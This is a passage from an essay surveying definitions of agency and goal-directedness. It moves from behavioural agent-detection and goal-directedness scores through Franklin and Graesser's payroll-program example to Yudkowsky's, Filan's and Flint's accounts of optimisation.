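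The verdict on wall-following depends on which goals are listed. Orseau and colleagues remark that it becomes less tempting to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls" once one sees the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". But avoiding walls was not among the four goals, and the gap might have been smaller if it had been. They accept this kind of dependence and call their definition of agency relative, because the probability reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

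A system need not plan to count as an agent in this sense. AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, contained a network that could play well without looking ahead, by turning each board position into a move. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while the goal of winning at go is easy to state. Block's chess table would count as an agent for the same reason, since the calculation uses only inputs and outputs.

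Orseau and colleagues also consider a more general version in which the devices include every computer program, with more weight on the shorter ones. But some of those programs consist of a planner and a goal, so they are effectively agents even though they count as devices. Describing an agent as a device then lengthens the description by at most the fixed length of a general planner, and the evidence for agency can never exceed that amount. One remedy is to penalise programs for running slowly as well as for being long, since a general planner may be short but takes a long time to run.

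### Short behaviours and accidents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, name two weaknesses in this approach. One is that it looks for a goal that compresses the behaviour, and very simple behaviour is too short to compress. Take a thermostat that detects only "cold" or "warm" and can only turn the heating on or off. Only four rules could connect its readings to its responses. If each rule starts with a weight of 1/4, the four rules together give the thermostat's whole record a probability of at least 1/4. A goal could at best give it a probability of 1, so the odds in favour of agency can never exceed 4 to 1, however long one watches. This may be why Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, where the rule and the goal are about equally simple to state.

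The other weakness is that a system can be optimal by accident. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, and the method uses only the rock's behaviour. A long and varied record makes such luck less likely but cannot rule it out. Kenton and colleagues instead ask whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects, a test that the thermostat fails unless one also counts its designers.

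### A goal for every behaviour

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that almost nothing follows from the mere fact that a system acts as if it had a goal. The paper leaves open whether a "true" agent needs anything more. Its observer knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs, and looks for an imaginary environment in which those responses would be the best possible. Each environment includes an event called success, and the best responses are those that maximise the probability of success occurring at least once. The environment therefore represents both what the system "believes" about the world and what it "wants".

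Every system has at least one such interpretation, even if it is trivial, such as a goal that nothing the system does can affect. Requiring an environment in which the system's behaviour is the only best one does not pick out agents either, because the systems that pass this test are exactly the deterministic ones, which always respond in the same way to the same history. For any deterministic system, there is a possible environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour would make its goal permanently unreachable. A random system fails the test because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and if the mixture is the best possible, each of those behaviours is just as good.

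A stone that never moves therefore passes, since one can credit it with the belief that any movement would be disastrous. This is a mathematical version of Dennett's lectern example. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a belief will rarely if ever help explain a real agent's behaviour, but they acknowledge that their framework cannot yet show which interpretations are better than others. They see this as a challenge for attempts to detect agents by their behaviour, such as that of Orseau and colleagues. The obvious answer is to give complicated goals less weight, since a goal that amounts to "do exactly this, then exactly that" is as long as the list of actions it is meant to explain.

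Under this framework, the beliefs that best fit an agent's behaviour may differ from what the evidence supports, even when the agent makes no mistake. Suppose a sailor in a lifeboat has two flares and wants a ship to see at least one. He fires the first to the north, where there is a 90 per cent chance that a ship sees it. If there is no ship in the north, there is one in the south. He cannot tell whether the first flare worked, but he should fire the second to the south, because another flare to the north could help only if the first had already succeeded. Someone who inferred his beliefs from this choice might conclude that he thought the ship was in the south. McGregor and colleagues show that we can always interpret an ideal agent as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided that we also take it to update as if it had not yet succeeded.

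### A score for a mouse

Another way to exclude tailor-made goals is to decide in advance what the goals may be about. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The better a decision can be predicted by assuming that it optimises a given utility function, the more goal-directed it is with respect to that function. The result is a score rather than a yes or no.

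In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a short corridor with cheese at one end, and goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. To score it, one first needs to know what a cheese-seeking mouse would do. MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that it would be perfect. For each level of success, they take the policy that is otherwise as random as possible. The probability of a move *d* is then

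*p*(*d*) = e^(*βU*(*d*)) / Σ e^(*βU*(*d*′)),

where *U*(*d*) is the utility of the move, the sum runs over all the moves available, and *β* measures how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. If *β* is 0 the mouse moves at random, and if *β* is very large it almost always makes the best move. The score is the average of

ln *p*(*d*) − ln(1/*n*)

over the moves that the mouse actually makes, with *β* set to whatever value predicts them best. The number of available moves is *n*, so the second term is what one would get by guessing.

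If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, the best value of *β* is ln 2, which gives the right move a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves.

Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, because half the *β* then gives the same predictions. The score is zero for a mouse that moves at random, and for any goal that the mouse cannot influence. But a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69 for the goal of getting it, since *β* can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They suggest that anyone who objects could add a minus sign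 in such cases.

They also tried the measure on a simulated 4-by-10 grid, in which an agent crosses from one corner to another along the edge of a cliff while wind sometimes blows it towards the drop. When the agent's randomness setting was raised from 0.1 to 0.5, so that it moved at random more often, its score for the goal that the grid rewarded fell from 2.4 to 0.20. A second version of the measure used a neural network to search for the best-fitting goal, and its score fell from 26.1 to 2.9.

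In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to two, three and then four in each direction. The agent followed the best policy each time. Its score for the rewarded goal fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose to 18.9. They explain that the score fell because more policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of trying. The small rise does not fit this explanation. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36 throughout. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal limited to those squares predicted its path better than the full rewarded goal did. The goal with the highest score may therefore be narrower than the one the policy was built to pursue.

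MacDermott and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on which variables the goals can be about. If a goal can be about the system's own actions, any deterministic system can get the maximum score, just as it passes McGregor's test. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it writes would reveal little. If the system aims at something that nobody has thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. The score also depends on where the system spends its time. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of the grid and get very different scores.

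### Who chooses the goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from such difficulties that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples involve goals that make no difference to what a mouse should do. If the cheese is missing, every path is equally good, so a wandering mouse behaves just like a cheese-seeking one. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every path is again optimal. They doubt whether MacDermott's proof that a system cannot be goal-directed towards what it cannot influence covers the black hole. But the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility, and if that holds, the mouse correctly scores zero for goal-directedness towards the black hole.

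Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it would run down the corridor the same way in each case. Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole, which might have been waiting for a mouse or for cream, raised the same problem for Braithwaite. More experiments, such as swapping the cheese for bread or feeding the mouse first, can separate some of these goals. But each experiment tests only the goals that somebody has thought of, and there is always a more specific one that fits the results so far.

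Rajcic and Søgaard also put a second mouse in the grid. If both mice want the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first to do. In the methods they survey for solving such problems, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This makes the measure hard to compute, but there may still be something to measure.

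Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept nearly all of this, because he claimed only that the intentional stance fits some systems much better than others. Two observers who agree on the variables, the candidate goals and the data will calculate the same score, just as two people who agree on a frame of reference will measure the same speed. But two goals might fit everything the mouse does and everything it would do in any experiment. Rajcic and Søgaard count such ambiguity against the measure, while Dennett would say there is no further fact about which goal the mouse had.

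## A payroll program: what separates an agent from ordinary software

A payroll program reads a file of hours and pay rates, works out everyone's pay and prints the payslips. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, used it as their main example of software that is not an agent. They wanted such an example because colleagues who heard them explain their work on autonomous agents often replied that agents sounded just like computer programs.

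The word "agent" had only recently become popular when Wooldridge and Jennings published *Intelligent agents* (1995). They recall that AI researchers gave little thought to building whole agents until the mid to late 1980s. By 1994 the consultancy Ovum was forecasting an agent industry worth $3.5 billion by 2000. Wooldridge and Jennings imagine a digital assistant that notices an email accepting its owner's conference paper and starts looking up travel options without being asked. They worry that "agent" will become a "noise" term if nobody discusses what it means.

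Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, used at 200 colleges and universities in 1995, defined an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser point out that this covers every program if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. The payroll program would qualify because it receives the hours as input and prints its output. This might not have bothered Russell and Norvig, who meant the notion as a tool for analysing systems and not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else, but it left the colleagues' question unanswered.

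Other definitions of the time were too narrow or too vague to separate agents from ordinary software. One from 1991 required purposeful action "in the real world", which excluded software altogether. An IBM white paper required "some degree of independence", and Franklin and Graesser wondered whether a payroll program would be independent enough if it started itself on a certain day each month.

### Franklin and Graesser's definition

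Franklin and Graesser looked for what people, most animals, some mobile robots and software agents have in common. They concluded that an autonomous agent is a system that

- is situated in an environment and is part of it;
- senses that environment;
- acts on it;
- does this over time;
- pursues its own agenda;
- acts so as to affect what it senses later.

The environment can be very simple. *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* (Franklin, 1997) describes a thermostat's environment as a single variable, the temperature. A program's environment can be a file system or a network. A system may be an agent in one environment and not in another. For example, a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in the dark.

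Franklin and Graesser say that an agent must sense and act without anyone else having to feed it input or interpret and use its output. "Over time" means that the agent keeps running, as a software agent typically does until it decides to stop. The last condition requires that the agent's actions affect what it later senses in its environment, as when a thermostat turns on the heating and later senses a warmer room.

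The payroll program does not meet the definition because its output does not normally affect what it senses later, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished letter fails for the same reasons. One that corrects mistakes as someone types might pass, although it does the same job. Thermostats and bacteria also pass. Franklin and Graesser admit that strange things can happen at the extremes of a definition, and they expect researchers to define more useful classes of agent by adding requirements such as learning or the ability to move between computers.

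It is debatable whether the payroll program fails the condition that an agent's output must affect its later input. Many payroll programs keep a running total of each employee's pay and tax for the year, so in March the program reads figures that it wrote in February. Franklin and Graesser treat files as part of the environment when they discuss Sumpy, a software agent that roams a Unix file system, compressing some files and backing up others. If the payroll program's files are also part of its environment, its output does affect its later input, and only the condition about time excludes it from being an agent. One could reply that the totals are the program's memory and so belong to the program, but then whether it meets the condition about input depends heavily on where one draws the line between the software and its environment.

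### Whose agenda it is

Sumpy's designers decided it should compress files, just as the payroll program's designers decided it should calculate pay. Franklin and Graesser allow an agent's agenda to come from evolution or from another agent who designed it in. Franklin traces every agenda to built-in sources of motivation he calls drives, and says that a thermostat has one drive, to keep the temperature within a range. The thermostat needs no separate representation of this drive, because its wiring is enough.

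But then it is hard to see why a payroll program lacks a drive to get the pay right. Franklin answers that the program is an instrument through which the user acts, as a carpenter acts on a nail with a hammer. A thermostat, by contrast, itself acts to keep the room warm. The difference seems to be that a clerk decides when to run the payroll and what to do with the result, while nobody tells the thermostat when to switch on or off. On this reading, a system's agenda is its own if the system pursues it without someone directing each step, wherever the agenda came from.

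This is much weaker than what Jonas or Barandiaran and colleagues mean by a system's own goals. In its favour, a bookkeeper who pays the staff is an agent even though her employer set the task, so a goal that comes from someone else does not by itself disqualify a system. But the bookkeeper can resign, and she took the job for reasons of her own, perhaps to pay her rent, while Sumpy has no further reason for compressing files.

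The agenda condition excludes some things that meet all the other conditions. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the pair can howl. It takes in sound, puts out sound, keeps going and affects its own later input, but it presumably has no agenda and so is not an agent. Yet the howl continues as reliably as a thermostat holds a temperature. The obvious difference is that somebody wanted the room at 20 degrees, while the howl is unwanted. If that is what gives the thermostat an agenda, the agenda depends on the people who made or bought it, and it is odd to call it the thermostat's own.

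### A cooperative light switch

Wooldridge and Jennings distinguish two uses of the word "agent" for computer systems. In the weak sense, an agent has autonomy, meaning it works without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. It has social ability, meaning it communicates with other agents or people in some kind of language. It is also reactive, responding in good time to changes around it, and "pro-active", taking the initiative. A thermostat is reactive, but it has no language and it is doubtful whether it ever takes the initiative. Franklin and Graesser asked what this definition would imply about a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language.

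In the strong sense, an agent has all these properties and people also design or describe it in mental terms, such as belief, intention and obligation. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance. Wooldridge and Jennings say that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires that stance.

Shoham's *Agent-oriented programming* (1993) gives the example of a light switch, which does not need to be described as an agent but can be. On this description, the switch is a very cooperative agent that can transmit current whenever it likes, but chooses to do so only when it believes that we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it. The description is consistent and fits everything the switch does, but Shoham says that it "does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to have a simpler description.

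Shoham nevertheless defined an agent as anything whose state someone views as made up of beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments, so agenthood is "in the mind of the programmer". But he required programmers who use these words to have a precise theory of what a belief is, a demonstration that some part of the machine conforms to the theory, and evidence that the theory helps them analyse or design the machine, which is lacking for the light switch.

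Shoham gives an example that passes the test. Network engineers reason that processor A does not yet know that the network is working again, and that processor B knows that A doesn't know, so B should hold back its next message. The engineers could replace "knows" with statements about the states of all the processors, but these would become too complicated to follow. Shoham also wanted to write programs in such terms. In one of his scenarios, a welding robot in a car factory turns down an urgent request because it has already promised to weld someone else's cars, and a coordinating program has to release it from part of the promise.

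Under Shoham's definition, a payroll program becomes an agent if a programmer chooses to analyse it in terms of beliefs and commitments. The definition therefore does not distinguish agents from ordinary software, and the programmer only has to decide whether the analysis is worth the effort. Franklin and Graesser wanted a program's status as an agent to depend on how it runs.

### A backup job, a web server and a spam filter

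Suppose an office computer copies all new and changed files to a second disk at two o'clock every morning. The backup job senses the files and acts by copying them. It also affects what it senses later, because it records which files it has copied and skips them the next night. But a scheduler starts it and it stops when it finishes, so it fails the condition about time, as the payroll program does.

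A programmer could easily change this by moving the timer into the backup program, which would then run all day and do nothing until two o'clock. Franklin and Graesser would have more reason to call this version an agent, though both versions copy the same files at the same time. They accept that a program's task doesn't determine whether it is an agent, and they count the part of Sumpy that backs up files as an agent in its own right. Still, the difference between the two versions seems a small basis for agency, since nobody could detect it from the copied files.

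Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, avoids this problem by asking what triggers the behaviour. He counts a system as reactive if it is triggered by a request, an event or a schedule, and it should make no difference which program contains the schedule. A proactive system has to judge for itself whether anything needs doing. Ferreira allows reactive systems to be agents, but only if they have some degree of all five elements: perception, intent, constraint, feedback and a capacity to weigh what matters in the present situation. The backup job seems to lack this last capacity, since it treats a shopping list and the company accounts alike.

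A web server runs for months, so it meets the condition about time. It receives requests and sends back pages in response. Those pages affect later requests, because they contain links that people click, but the server would send the same pages if nobody ever clicked on anything. It therefore acts "so as to" affect what it senses later if any effect on later input is enough, but not if the effect has to serve its agenda, as warming the room serves the thermostat's. Franklin and Graesser's explanation suggests the looser reading, since they say only that an agent's actions "may" affect its later sensing.

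The stricter reading makes better sense of their examples. A payroll program that overpays someone may receive a corrected file the next month, and under the looser reading this would count towards its being an agent. Some web servers would qualify even under the stricter reading. If a server measures its own load and turns away the heaviest users until the load falls, it works much like a thermostat.

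A spam filter sorts incoming mail and learns from its owner's corrections. It runs continuously, and its decisions affect what it learns. If it wrongly sends a client's messages to the junk folder and the owner never looks there, no correction arrives and the filter keeps making the mistake. Its decisions have affected its later input, but not in a way that helps it do its job. The filter would also meet the stricter condition if it occasionally put a doubtful message in the inbox to learn from the owner's response.

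Franklin and Graesser list learning as an optional property, so it does not decide whether a program is an agent. Learning matters more to Wissuchek and Zschech, who treat agency as a matter of degree in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) and measure it by interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. They grant interactivity and limited autonomy to programs that have learned to sort things into fixed categories, but note that such programs cannot change their own objectives. A spam filter that keeps learning is also adaptable to some extent. On their view, it is therefore more of an agent than the backup job, and there is no need for a yes-or-no judgement about whether it is an agent.

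### Numbers that sort themselves

Sorting a list of numbers is one of software's most ordinary tasks. Usually one program looks at the whole list and moves the numbers around. In *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024) instead gave each number its own small program. They wanted a model of how an embryo's cells arrange themselves in the right order from head to tail, and they wanted it to be simple enough that no hidden mechanism could explain any surprises.

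Each number follows one of three rules adapted from textbook sorting methods. Under the bubble rule, a number swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that neighbour is smaller. Under the insertion rule, it swaps with a larger left neighbour, but only once everything to its left is in order. Under the selection rule, each number has a target position, at first the far left. If the number there is larger, the two swap, and if it is smaller, the target moves one position to the right.

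Lists of 100 numbers sorted themselves under all three rules. Zhang and colleagues then made some of the numbers faulty. Some faulty numbers never started a swap but could still be moved by others, while the rest could not move at all. With three faulty numbers that others could move, the bubble rule left an average of 2.64 numbers out of order and the selection rule left 13.24. With three that could not move, the selection rule did better, leaving 2.91 out of order compared with 5.37 for the bubble rule. The self-sorting lists ended with fewer errors than lists sorted by a central program with the same faults.

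Zhang and colleagues also report that the lists sometimes became less sorted before they became more so, which they call delayed gratification. They follow the psychologist William James, who contrasted a person who will go round an obstacle with a magnet that only pulls straight towards its target. Their measure of sortedness is the percentage of numbers that are larger than the one to their left, with the leftmost counted automatically. Delayed gratification is

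*D* = (gain − loss) / loss,

where the loss is a fall in sortedness and the gain is the rise that follows it. Under the bubble rule *D* averaged 0.24 with no faulty numbers and 0.37 with three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lists backtrack more when there are obstacles, and so are not just wandering at random.

For example, the list 2, 4, 1, 3 is 75 per cent sorted. If 4 and 1 swap, the list becomes 2, 1, 4, 3 and sortedness falls to 50 per cent. Two more swaps give 1, 2, 4, 3 (75 per cent) and then 1, 2, 3, 4 (100 per cent).

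But one could also measure progress by counting all the pairs in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbours. In this example the count goes 3, 2, 1, 0. Every swap under the bubble and insertion rules puts one pair of neighbours in order and leaves the order of all other pairs unchanged, so by this measure the list never moves away from its goal, even when some numbers are faulty. The centrally sorted versions of these two methods also showed more delayed gratification as faults increased, so the effect does not depend on giving each number its own program.

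In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues mixed the rules at random within a list. The lists still sorted themselves, but while they did so, numbers with the same rule tended to cluster, although the program gave no number any information about another's rule. With bubble and selection mixed, the share of neighbours that followed the same rule rose from 0.5 to a peak of 0.72 and then fell. Some of this rise was chance, since the share peaked at 0.65 in a control where the two supposed rules were identical. When one rule sorted upwards and another downwards, the lists stopped changing before they were fully sorted in either direction.

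Speed probably explains much of the clustering. Lists sorted by the selection rule needed about 1,100 swaps on average, compared with about 2,450 to 2,480 for the other two rules. Numbers following the selection rule therefore tend to reach their places early and sit together until the slower ones arrive. Zhang and colleagues tested this by allowing repeated values, so that numbers with the same rule could stay together in a sorted list. The clusters lasted to the end in the two mixtures that included selection, as expected from the difference in speed.

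Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no magic here", since everything follows from the rules. They still speak of competencies and "the beginnings of minimal agency", because the lists reach a target state despite obstacles and no line of code deals with faulty numbers or clustering. They think people who assume simple systems lack such abilities will fail to look for them. Each number also fits Franklin and Graesser's definition surprisingly well. It senses its neighbours and swaps places, which changes the neighbours it senses next, and it continues until the list is in order.

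A critic can accept these results without seeing any reason to speak of agency. The forum user vladiim, in *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, objects that giving each number its own rule creates a different system from the original algorithm, and that researchers have known for decades that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. The clustering was unexpected, but a difference in speed explains it without attributing preferences to the numbers. Talk of competencies may then add as little as Shoham's description of the light switch. Zhang and colleagues can reply that such talk was useful before anyone had the explanation, because it led them to run the experiment. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, try to end what they call the "cognition wars" over such claims by defining biological intelligence as efficiency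 of search, which would at least give both sides something to measure.

### Software that makes its own plans

Foster (2026) gives a much narrower definition in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, summed up as "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Foster's agent has four parts, written (*G*, *Π*, *M*, *E*). *G* is a goal, which may be incomplete and may change. *Π* is a policy generator, which works out what to do from the goal, the observations so far, the agent's memory and the means available. *M* is memory that lasts between interactions and influences later behaviour. *E* is the set of actions the agent can take and observations it can receive.

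In Foster's definition, *Π* is mainly what separates an agent from a payroll program. When a timesheet is missing, a payroll program does what its programmers specified, such as stopping with an error message. A system that has only the goal of paying everyone correctly by Friday might look for the missing hours in the building's entry records, or write to the employee's manager, although nobody had listed these as options. Foster's definition requires this kind of open-ended planning, but it does not require the goal to be the system's own, and in his account a person normally supplies it.

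Foster's definition excludes a language model that answers each prompt separately, because it has no memory and pursues no goal from one prompt to the next. It excludes a robot that follows a fixed path. It also excludes a Kubernetes operator, a program that compares the actual state of a group of computers with the state its users want and corrects any difference by a fixed procedure. A thermostat does the same for a room, so the definition would exclude it too, along with the backup job and the ordinary web server.

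Foster concedes that the large neural networks inside current agents are themselves fixed functions while they run, but he thinks it matters that designers did not have to list the useful behaviours or describe in advance how each task works. He places systems on a scale from fixed procedures through adjustable policies and planners to open-ended policy generation, and uses "agency" for the far end. A chess program that looks ahead would fall just short because, although it works out its moves during the game, its programmers gave it a complete description of what every move does.

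Foster calls his definition deliberately restrictive. He wants to identify software that needs new kinds of control because nobody can inspect its plans before it makes them. Such controls include budgets the software must plan around and limits on what it may do in someone's name. A thermostat presents no such problem, whether or not it is an agent in Franklin and Graesser's sense.

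## A ball in a valley and a bottle cap: agency as optimisation

Foster's agent and a payroll program differ in how they work. But agents also affect what happens, so one could try to recognise them by their results. If a pack of cards comes out of a shuffle in perfect order, most people will suspect that somebody wanted it that way.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this suspicion into a number in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Optimising, in his sense, means steering the world towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. He measures it by how unlikely a random choice among all possible outcomes would be to do at least as well:

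optimisation power = log₂(*N* / *n*).

Here *N* is the number of possible outcomes and *n* is the number at least as good as the actual one, including the actual one. The result is in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the actual one.

Suppose a house has ten lights, each either on or off, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. For someone who wants as many lights on as possible, only one combination is at least as good as having all ten on, so that outcome scores log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. If nine are on, 11 combinations are at least as good, and the score falls to 6.5 bits. With five on, it is 0.7 bits.

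For a burglar who wants darkness, having all ten lights on is the worst outcome. All 1,024 combinations are at least as good, so it scores zero. The measure therefore can't give a number until somebody supplies a preference ordering.

This makes it easy to cheat. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has about one chance in a billion of coming up, so it scores 30 bits if we suppose a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky replies, much as Dennett might, that we are justified in supposing such a mind only if doing so shortens the description of what happens next and no better description does without wants.

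A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that even an unlikely success can be evidence against an optimiser. Suppose anybody who cared about the lights would certainly have turned on all ten. Finding nine on then shows that nobody cared, although at least nine would be on by chance only about once in 93 times. Another commenter compared a climber who walks up the only hill in a landscape with one who finds the highest of many peaks. The second seems more capable, but both get the same score if the landscapes are the same size. Yudkowsky answered that he was measuring how small a target the climber hits, not how much effort it takes, because a problem that is hard for one kind of searcher may be trivial for another.

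The count also treats all outcomes as equally likely in advance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) reviews several proposed measures in a more general setting that gives each outcome a default probability, such as its probability if nobody acts. If each light has a 90 per cent chance of being on anyway, all ten will be on about 35 per cent of the time, so getting them all on should score only about 1.5 bits. That seems right, but it makes the score depend on what would have happened otherwise.

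### The bottle cap and the liver

In 2018 the AI researcher Daniel Filan argued against definitions that rely on such comparisons, including Yudkowsky's. As he summarises them in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, these definitions count a system as optimising for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system were missing or randomly scrambled.

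Without a cap, the water in a bottle would evaporate, or spill if somebody knocked the bottle over. By this test, the cap is optimising for keeping water in the bottle. Filan thought it was just a rigid object made by someone who wanted the water to stay there. He admitted that Yudkowsky could exclude the cap, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of it than one that involves goals.

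His second example, his own liver, has no such simple description. If it stopped working, he would die and earn no more money, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance, and better to say that it breaks down waste products and makes proteins.

The reply that the liver's real goal must be his health, because it affects his income only through his health, leads to a regress. The liver affects his health only through his blood, and his blood only through particular chemical reactions. Unless something stops the regress, the liver's goal becomes whatever it immediately does, and everything has a goal of that kind.

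Filan concluded that a definition of optimisation should refer to what goes on inside the system. Training a neural network by rewarding it may produce a network that itself chooses actions by optimising something, and that something may match the reward during training but not afterwards. Filan wanted a definition that would help people discover this by inspecting the network before running it. He later said his underlying view was that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet produced the definition he wanted.

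He also found that the comparison fails in the other direction. He modelled his counterexamples on Harry Frankfurt's cases about moral responsibility, in which a person does something that would have happened anyway. Suppose a gardener waters her tomatoes every evening, and a neighbour is ready to do it if she forgets, but she never does. The tomatoes do no better than they would have without her, but she is surely trying to keep them alive.

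### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint considered the whole system, including whatever the optimising changes, instead of asking which object does the optimising. He called a system an *optimising system* if it tends to move from any state in a large set (the *basin of attraction*) into a smaller *target set*, and still does so after a disturbance along the way (a *perturbation*). Nagel had required similar persistence of goal-directed systems.

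Flint imagines a sealed chamber that contains builders, materials, food and a plan for a house. If nobody interferes, the builders will finish the house. If someone removes a wall at night, they will put it back the next day. Many starting arrangements of people and materials lead to the house, but only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of those materials match the plan.

He found the same behaviour in a few lines of code that calculate the square root of two. The program minimises

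*f*(*x*) = (*x*² − 2)²,

which is zero when *x*² = 2. It starts with an estimate, works out the slope of *f* at that point and moves the estimate a little way downhill:

new *x* = *x* − *s* × 4*x*(*x*² − 2),

where *s* sets the size of the step. Then it does the same again, until the slope is almost zero.

Flint's program uses very small steps, with *s* = 0.001, but the pattern is easier to see with *s* = 0.05. From a starting estimate of 1, the program goes to 1.2, 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41, approaching 1.4142. Suppose someone overwrites the estimate with 2 just after it reaches 1.39. The slope there is 16, so the program subtracts 0.8 and gets 1.2. It then goes through 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41 as before, so the interference delays the program but does not change the answer.

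Few programs can do this. If someone overwrites a variable in a web server while it is handling a request, the server will probably crash or send the wrong page. The square-root program can recover from a change to one variable, but changing its other variables or its code would usually break it too.

Even the estimate is less robust than Flint suggests when he writes that the program can start from any number. At 0, the slope is zero, so the program stops immediately with the wrong answer. From −1, it approaches −1.4142, the negative square root of two. From 100, even with Flint's small steps, the next estimate is about −3,900 and the one after that is much further out, like the torpedo that turned too sharply. These failures don't contradict Flint's definition, because he holds that every basin has an edge. He says that a system "dies" when it is pushed over that edge and no longer moves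 towards its old target.

Some systems have no basin. If a player moves one ball while the others are bouncing around a billiard table, they will all come to rest in different places. If something nudges a satellite, it enters a slightly different orbit and does not tend to return to the old one. Flint therefore counts neither as an optimising system. His verdict on the satellite depends on the target, though. Drag from the thin air gradually brings down a satellite in low orbit, so it will end up as wreckage on the ground from many different starting orbits. If the wreckage is the target, the satellite is an optimising system.

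### A ball, a tree and a robot

A ball placed anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom. If someone kicks it halfway down, it still gets there unless the kick sends it over the ridge. Flint accepts that the ball and the valley form an optimising system, though a weak one. A fence across the slope would stop the ball.

He then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If the robot is clever enough, it will lift the ball over the fence. The system now withstands many more kinds of disturbance, and one could build a series of systems between the ball alone and the ball with the robot. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, measured by *robustness*, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be.

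But cutting a wire or changing one bit of memory may disable the robot, while almost no microscopic change could stop a ball from rolling downhill. Flint uses the word *duality* for how far a system divides into a part that does the optimising and a part that is optimised. A robot moving a vase has high duality. It can move the vase from almost any starting position, but small damage to the robot can end the process.

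A tree has none. Flint imagines a sealed 100-metre cube of soil and air containing a single tree. The tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and may do so even after someone cuts it off at the base of the trunk. Its exact shape depends on what has happened to it, so there are many target states, but they are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the same atoms.

Flint concludes that the tree does not divide into an optimiser and something optimised. Natural selection explains how such trees came to exist, but it is not in the cube. The DNA is in the cube, but each cell has its own copy, and damage to a few copies makes little difference. DNA also does nothing without the rest of the cell, just as a robot's code does nothing without the robot. Flint classes the tree as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent. His example of an agent is a robot that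 moves a ball to a chosen place.

Duality cannot be the whole difference between them, at least if fragility indicates duality. An AI system that runs on many computers and keeps working when one fails is harder to break than the robot, but that hardly makes it less of an agent. In the discussion that followed his essay, Flint agreed that high duality is a poor sign that an AI is at work.

His third property, *retargetability*, looks more promising. A system has it if a microscopic change gives it a new target and leaves it just as robust. Reversing a sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point in the valley instead of the lowest. Without the robot, no such change will make the ball roll to a different place. The tree falls in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require the same genetic change in all its cells at once. Flint suggests that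 retargetability like the robot's may point to a concept similar to that of an agent.

I doubt that they do. A thermostat is much easier to retarget than a cat, because anyone can turn the dial. Retargetability is useful to someone who wants to use a system for their own ends, but it is no reason to think the system has more ends of its own.

### Flint's answer to Filan

Flint's definition easily excludes the bottle cap. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If a water molecule gets out, nothing brings it back. The definition excludes a rock keeping its shape on a beach for the same reason.

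A bottle with an ordinary cap would still not be an optimising system if he had also counted states with water outside the bottle as starting states, because the cap would not bring the water back in. This matters because one might object that he chose the basin to get this result. The result would change for an imaginary cap that let water in and never let it out. Over time, the vapour in a sealed room would collect in the bottle, and the room would be an optimising system, though few people would call that cap an agent either.

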